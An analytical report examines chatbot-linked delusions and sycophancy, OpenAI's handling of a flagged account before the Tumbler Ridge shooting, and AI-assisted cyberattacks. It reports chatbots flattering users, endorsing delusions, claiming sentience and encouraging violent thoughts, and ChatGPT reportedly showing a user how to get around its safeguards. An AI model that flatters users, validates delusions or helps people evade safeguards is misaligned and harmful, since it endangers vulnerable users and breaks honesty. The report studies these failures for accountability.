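In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought the contradiction of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine might set off psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, adds that he also argued that people understand little of how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia.

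Østergaard illustrated the risk with imagined patients. One thought a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another thought he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet's climate. Nobody had verified a real case, and Østergaard mainly asked clinicians to get to know the technology so they could recognise the symptoms. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he later said the editorial began with a "gut feeling" he had after trying chatbots himself.

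Østergaard returned to the subject two years later in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). By then, users, relatives and journalists were writing to him about very long conversations that had turned odd ideas into fixed beliefs. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025.

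The new accounts resembled the imagined ones. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) lists the common themes, which include users' beliefs that they have discovered something new about the world or that the chatbot is spying on them. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip) cites the case of a 47-year-old Canadian man who became convinced he had found a revolutionary mathematical theory after a chatbot repeatedly endorsed it.

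Press stories seldom include a full medical history, so reports by clinicians are better evidence. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old medical professional in the United States who had never had psychosis, but who had depression, took a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. After a long stretch on call with almost no sleep, she asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her "You're not crazy" and that she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Three months later, after she had again lost sleep, the delusion came back, largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse suggests the chatbot may have been incidental, but they conclude from her chat logs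 that it helped to form the first delusion.

A Danish man in his twenties had fewer other risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs, though his thesis and illness in the family were putting him under strain. Over weeks of intense use, ChatGPT confirmed his belief that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. He told hospital staff that some of his ideas had come up in conversation with ChatGPT, but they did not pursue it. The chatbot's role became known only about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

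### How common it is, and what causes it

Two groups have searched hospital records for such cases. Østergaard's group screened nearly 54,000 Danish patients with mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism reports that the search found 181 mentions of chatbots in patients' notes. The researchers identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions.

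*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more people arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words, narrowed the results to patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read the remaining notes themselves. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the study, reports that this left 73 patients, and that the researchers judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them.

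| | Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Harm counted | delusions, mania, suicidal thoughts, eating disorders | psychotic symptoms |
| Patients affected | 38 | 28 |
| Rate per 10,000 patients | about 7 | about 1.3 |

The Danish rate is higher partly because that study counted more kinds of harm. Both rates are probably too low, since records include only what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down, and the Danish man's case shows that staff can easily miss the connection. Østergaard told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that his group had seen only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thought part of the rise in Danish cases came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. Neither rate applies to the public, because everyone in both studies was already receiving psychiatric care and many may never have used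 a chatbot.

The Vanderbilt study is more informative about who is at risk. In 18 of the 28 patients, the chatbot had amplified a distorted belief they already held, and in only three it had set off symptoms where there had been none. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots in an everyday way. People who are newly ill may be more easily swayed, but the numbers are small and doctors may ask new patients more questions.

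Cause is harder to establish than these cases suggest. Suppose that in an ordinary year 20 adults in every 100,000 have a first episode of psychosis. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. At that rate, about 100,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would talk to it about their delusions, and some would have delusions about ChatGPT, just as patients described by psychiatrists as early as 1919 believed in an "influencing machine". The illness may also come first and lead someone to spend their nights talking to a chatbot.

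Conversation logs offer some evidence that chatbots may contribute to delusions as well as feature in them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or undue agreement, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. In a third of the cases in which a user admitted to thoughts of violence, the chatbot's reply was encouraging. The participants volunteered or came through a support group because they had suffered harm, so the figures don't show how common such conversations are.

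Østergaard has called for an experiment that varies how readily a chatbot agrees with people, which would be a better test of whether chatbots cause delusions. He told Aarhus University he was "quite certain" that they can, but added that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until somebody tests it. There is reasonably good evidence that chatbots can reinforce delusions, at least in people who are already ill or close to it. Nobody has proved that chatbots can make an otherwise healthy person psychotic, or established how many users they harm.

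### Sycophancy before the harm

Østergaard's follow-up connected the cases with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when the user is wrong. AI developers had been measuring sycophancy since 2022.

Sycophancy arises partly from the way companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and the company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

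In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more sycophantic, and that training on human feedback did not fix this and sometimes made it worse. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe that work and extend it to Google's models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, published in the same month as Østergaard's editorial. They gave the models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected almost every one. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

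Wei and colleagues also offered a partial remedy, which was to train the models further on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. The models then repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often, and all but the smallest mostly stopped accepting false sums. The extra training took six hours on 512 chips for the largest model, which is little for a company of Google's size. But they noted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in early trials, so a developer reading the paper might have thought that finished products were safe.

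*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., October 2023) reported tests of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by as much as 27%, although GPT-4 was less affected than the others. The researchers also examined 15,000 of the human comparisons between answers that Anthropic used in training. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, though they were also more likely to prefer a truthful one.

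None of this research was about mental illness. The developers had measured the behaviour that could harm the people Østergaard had described as at risk, but the two lines of work were separate.

### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy became widely known in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. It also began to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

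Before release, OpenAI ran its usual tests. Results looked good on automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots but had not made their work part of the release process.

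OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI weighed the good results against the staff's vague unease and released the update because the trial users liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

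The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested it by asking whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the trial.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. The company acknowledged that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this behaviour raised mental health concerns.

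The faulty version was in use for less than a week, so it cannot account for most of the harm people reported. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions a complaint made to the Federal Trade Commission in March, before the update. In it, a woman said ChatGPT had told her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication. The Commission received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia.

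### Changes to products, and the lawsuits

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. In August 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would refer distressed users to crisis lines and that staff would review conversations in which a user threatened physical harm. This review process is also relevant to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Anthropic added mental health safeguards to Claude, and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended role-play for people under 18.

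In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed safeguards that would have stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide methods with him. In November two legal groups filed seven more suits against the company, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Like the researchers, plaintiffs who say a chatbot caused a delusion have difficulty showing what would have happened without the chatbot.

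Congress also held five hearings in 2025 on chatbots and mental health, and 42 state attorneys general demanded that December that developers protect users from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Binding rules came more slowly. Kumari and Otermans judged in February 2026 that existing AI regulation dealt mainly with data protection, bias and content, and did little to address long or emotionally intense conversations.

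*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the products had improved. It tested a range of models, including GPT-4o and both older and newer ones, on 589 excerpts from real conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, by 18 people who had experienced delusions. Another AI system judged each reply. The table gives the share of replies that showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion.

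| Model | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |

The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the shares would be much lower in ordinary use. The AI judge also agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time. The differences between OpenAI's models are still large enough to be informative. GPT-4o did worse than the model before it, so on this measure the problem grew after the warnings of 2023, and GPT-5.4 later did better than both models.

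The models still respond less safely in long conversations. Across the test, they failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and in 41% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. A developer that tests only short exchanges will therefore underestimate the danger to the people most at risk, who talk to chatbots for hours.

### Was it a failure of foresight or of response?

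The answers to the five questions depend on whose decision is being judged, and when. Østergaard's editorial was a forecast on record, although it gave no probability. It was specific enough to help a developer choose a safeguard, such as checking whether its chatbot endorsed a delusional claim. But he addressed it to psychiatrists, and there is no evidence that it reached anyone at an AI company in 2023. For the harm to mental health, the test therefore stops at the second question, and the failure was initially one of foresight. Developers needed a way to hear from psychiatrists rather than better forecasting, since the forecast already existed.

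OpenAI's release of the April 2025 update was a failure of response. The company already knew about the risk of sycophancy from published research and its own discussions. It could easily have kept the previous version in use while it investigated, and it restored that version a few days later anyway. It should have built a sycophancy test in the 18 months after Sharma and colleagues published their results, which covered OpenAI's own models.

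The limited evidence in 2023 was a good reason not to adopt expensive safeguards, but a much weaker reason not to adopt cheap ones. A developer could argue that it had only an editorial, with no cases and no figures for how often the harm would occur, and that companies cannot act on every such worry. Suppose a chatbot had 100 million users, and one in 100,000 would suffer a serious episode that did $50,000 of harm. The total harm would be $50 million. A safeguard that prevented a fifth of it would save $10 million, so a $20 million redesign would not be worth its cost even if the harm were certain. But if a test and some retraining prevented as much harm for $500,000, they would be worth their cost as long as the probability of the harm occurring was above 5%.

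By the spring of 2025, the reply was no longer adequate for costly measures either. With 500 million users and the other assumptions unchanged, the redesign would save $50 million and break even at a probability of 40%. After the complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and the GPT-4o episode, it would have been hard to put the probability below 40%. The clearest date is 2 May 2025, when OpenAI published its longer account, in which it connected sycophancy with mental health and wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

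The missing figures were also a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for anyone else. Outside researchers had to wait until patients reached a hospital and a clinician wrote down the word "chatbot", and the Vanderbilt results did not appear until October 2026. OpenAI had the conversations, and later used its own data to estimate how many users showed signs of problems such as suicidal intent.

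## The flagged ChatGPT account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. OpenAI's warning was about one person, whereas the warnings about deepfakes and delusions concerned whole populations. The company had a written rule for when to call the police, so the case is evidence about both the rule and how people applied it.

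### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI confirmed the outline of these events in a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because "based on what we could see at that time" it had not found credible and imminent planning. The company told reporters that it had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

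What happened inside the company is less certain. The main account, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the scenarios as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

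Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after her name became public. In September 2026 an American journalist published some of her conversations, which showed that ChatGPT had given her instructions for getting around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). A November media report alleged that ChatGPT had given her advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

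The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) also had warnings about the shooter. Officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, the Journal reported. Mother Jones (2026) adds that she had been hospitalized involuntarily and had started a fire at home in 2023. Police later returned the guns, though the authorities say she used different ones in the attack. Before the attack, neither the RCMP nor OpenAI knew about both the household and the ChatGPT conversations.

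### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. Their complaints go further than the Journal's report, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

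Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and said the investigators report to Kwon. He also denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. These denials are compatible with the Journal's report that some employees wanted to call the police and their leaders refused.

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province accuses the company of negligence and argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court had tested these allegations at the time of filing. The week before, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia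 because they involve its police, mental health services and gun regulation. The province's attorney general replied that the province had sued in California because the decision not to report was made in the United States.

OpenAI has also refused to give the province the chat records. In October it went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Until a court or the company releases the full record, outsiders cannot check how alarming the June messages were.

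### How OpenAI changed its rule

In June 2025, OpenAI would refer a user to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Two months later, it published a policy saying that it "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat. The version of 28 April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), says that the company does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The risk must still meet both conditions, but OpenAI now requires less evidence, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

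O'Leary had announced the relaxed criteria in February. She also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Mental health and behavioural experts were already helping with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 to the police if it were discovered today. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

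Some of these changes may have come before the attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", but the company did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI might have referred Van Rootselaar in time by applying them to accounts it had already banned. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company for such a review, covering every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

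### What a looser rule would cost

A looser rule for referring accounts to the police catches more attackers but sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's staff review 10,000 flagged accounts, and that five belong to people who will commit an attack. Under a strict rule, staff refer one of the five and 0.1% of everyone else, while under a looser rule they refer four of the five and 2% of everyone else.

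| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 1 | 4 |
| Other people referred | about 10 | about 200 |
| Total referrals | about 11 | about 204 |
| Share of referrals that are right | about 9% | about 2% |

Under the looser rule, about 98% of the people staff refer to police are harmless, even though staff refer only 2% of the harmless people they review. Future attackers are so rare that this small error rate produces fifty mistaken referrals for each correct one. If staff reviewed a million accounts in a year with the same mix, police forces would receive about 20,400 referrals.

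A 2% success rate may still be good enough. In the example, the looser rule adds 193 referrals and identifies three more attackers. If the police can stop one in ten of the attackers they hear about, the extra referrals would prevent 0.3 attacks, or about one per 640 referrals. If each referral costs $5,000 in police time and harm to people wrongly suspected, preventing one attack would cost about $3.2 million, which is cheap if the attack would have killed eight people. But if the police could stop only one attacker in 200, the cost would be about $64 million, and the case for the looser rule would be much weaker.

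The police can also shorten the list, because they have records that a chatbot company does not. Suppose they have dealt with weapons or a mental health crisis at the homes of two of the four attackers and 5% of the other 200 people. Checking their records first would leave 12 people, two of them attackers. A one-in-six chance that a person is an attacker is a far better basis for a visit than a one-in-fifty chance. The RCMP had a record of this kind for Van Rootselaar's home.

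### Privacy and the missing figures

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police often respond badly to reports. When OpenAI described its policy in August 2025, Futurism asked how it would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get the police sent to that person. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could lead to a police visit.

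These are good reasons to refer few people to the police and to check their identities carefully. They are weaker reasons for keeping silent about an account that staff have already read, because the company has by then invaded the user's privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) would rather companies disclosed more about their practices than reported more people.

OpenAI discloses little that would help settle the matter. Its *Trust & transparency* page for January to June 2026 does not include the number of users the company referred to the police over violence. The page does list 126,597 child safety reports to an American clearinghouse, or about 700 a day, which shows that a company can report on a large scale. But judging an abusive image that already exists is easier than predicting what someone will do.

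The page also lists 28 emergency requests from government agencies. OpenAI counted ten in the previous six months, one of which led it to disclose data. These figures cover only requests made to OpenAI, so they don't show how often the company alerts the authorities on its own initiative. A useful report would say how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they referred to the police, and what the police found. The results of the review Solomon asked for would be a start. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that if Canada had already had an online safety regulator covering chatbots, the government would have known the companies' referral thresholds without summoning their representatives to Ottawa.

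### Judgment, threshold or channel

OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense in June 2025. The shooting also does not prove that the risk looked credible then, because hindsight bias makes the messages seem more significant now. If the plaintiffs can show that public relations staff overruled investigators who thought the case met the threshold, individuals will deserve much more of the blame.

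OpenAI's lack of a direct contact point with Canadian police was not the main problem either, since it reached the RCMP two days after the attack and could have done so in June. A better channel would have made no difference once the company had decided to send the police nothing. It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew that Van Rootselaar was troubled, and British Columbia's claim about one telephone call is plausible but unproved.

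Most of the fault lay in the threshold's requirement of imminence. That requirement makes sense for deciding whether to send officers at once, but people can plan an attack for months, and the clearest sign may come too late. In April 2025, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people. According to chat logs described by Mother Jones, the accused man asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he began firing. Earlier he had mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. None of these earlier messages would clearly have met a test of imminence, but together they gave good reason to investigate him.

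OpenAI learned of the Florida shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed was the suspect's and passed the information to the police. So about two months before it reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, it had a recent case it could check its rule against. Rewriting the criteria would have taken little work, and O'Leary's letter implies that the new criteria would have reversed the decision. By the five questions, this was a failure of response, though it began when OpenAI wrote the rule and continued when it left the rule unchanged after the Florida shooting.

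The rule also gave staff too few choices. They could ban a user or call the police, and a ban did little to stop someone who could open another account. One threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people planning violence often get around bans. Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise, offer an option between the two. They gather information from family, schools and police before deciding how to intervene, and a company could consult one well before it was sure enough to report a user as an imminent danger.

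## AI-assisted cyberattacks from forecast to surge

Warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks were public for years, unlike OpenAI's concerns about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, which the company kept to itself. Some of the warnings came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that advises almost anyone who runs a computer network. In the autumn of 2026 the attacks rose sharply, and the NCSC judged that ordinary precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

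Many cyberattacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider into a system. Attackers write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The software's maintainers can release a patch to remove the flaw, but it protects only those who install it. A flaw with no patch yet, often because the maintainers do not know about it, is called a zero-day.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2025

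*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was an early survey of the danger. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who later helped to found Anthropic. The paper argued that AI would weaken a trade-off that limits attackers. A mass scam email reaches millions of people but fools few, while a message written for one victim works better but takes more labour. If AI did that labour, attackers could send tailored messages on a mass scale. The paper therefore predicted more attackers, more attacks and more targets. It considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, but it gave no probabilities or date for the rise.

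The NCSC's forecasts are easier to check because they cover fixed periods and use a government scale that gives each verbal term a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, and "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged it almost certain that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years. It expected AI to do this by improving familiar methods, such as researching targets and writing deceptive emails. The biggest gain for novices would be in deceiving people, while advanced uses would remain limited to attackers with expertise, money and good data. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the agency noted that such a breakthrough could change the outlook for zero-days.

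The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, was more detailed. The agency expected the most significant development to be AI that helped people find flaws and write exploits. The agency was almost certain that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks, already down to days, would shrink further. It expected most groups to use commercial or freely available models rather than build their own. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and thought skilled people would have to stay involved. It also cautioned more generally that "technical surprise is likely".

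### Claude Mythos Preview

The surprise came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model could also write exploits, and in Linux it combined several flaws to take full control of a machine.

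In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far this exceeded expectations. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

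The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 organisations published serious flaws at more than three and a half times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that the model was better than others at finding flaws (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Epoch AI's results are compatible with his view, though they show that the model had a clear lead in writing exploits.

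Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source software is free for anyone to use and modify, and volunteers maintain much of it. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that researchers explore this kind of controlled access.

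Anthropic also briefed the US Commerce Department and the American cybersecurity agency, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates.

The head start would last only until others caught up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he said defenders had "something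 like six months" before those models matched the leading ones at finding bugs. He thought every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit new flaws cheaply.

In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded that adversaries could reach Mythos Preview's level by November 2026 or sooner, based on an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI's figure gives a similar date. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the trend would reach the same level in November.

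### How many flaws were fixed

Finding the flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The company said it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more patches soon.

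Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of flaws of every severity that its models have found in open-source software. The table compares the November figures with those Anthropic gave in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

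The share of flaws patched doubled over those five months, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Even if every patch had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws (61%) would still have had no known patch in November, well after the 90 days had passed for all of them.

Several things make the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic's count misses some patches, and some reports are mistaken, since the company sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found that Claude also overrates their severity. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of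 them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed 202, so all these totals deserve some caution. But the count also makes the backlog look better than it is in one respect, because it includes patches that maintainers have released, whether or not anyone has installed them.

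Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies repair their own software, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers.

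### The autumn surge

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) explains how organisations can defend themselves against the tools involved, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These let an AI model carry out the steps of an intrusion, trying one approach after another and learning from each failure. Security testers use them to check their own defences, but attackers had also adopted them, running them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

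The most prominent framework was Artex. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers apparently used it to break into the European Commission in October, and that the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. In a later warning, on 5 December, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, 2026).

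The NCSC gave no number for the rise, but Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports figures for Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, nearly eight times the spring rate or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports do not establish how many. The jump could also come partly from one flaw in a widely used product, or from organisations reporting breaches more readily.

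There are good reasons to doubt that AI is the main cause of the attacks. The NCSC itself says the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools did not let them do anything beyond a typical attacker's abilities. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated.

But long-standing neglect alone cannot explain a rise that began in September. The weaknesses already existed, but attackers became able to find them more quickly and cheaply. AI is therefore a good explanation of the timing of the incidents in which investigators recognised one of the frameworks, even though better security would have stopped those attacks. The evidence is weaker for breaches overall, because nobody has published a count that separates AI-assisted attacks from others.

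### Would good practice have been enough?

The NCSC's claim that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen is credible because the agency investigates incidents and has access to classified intelligence. Its examples include a forgotten digital key and an unprotected connection between programs, which an organisation can fix without new technology. Attackers who could get in through such weaknesses would have gained little extra from Mythos Preview's ability to find zero-days.

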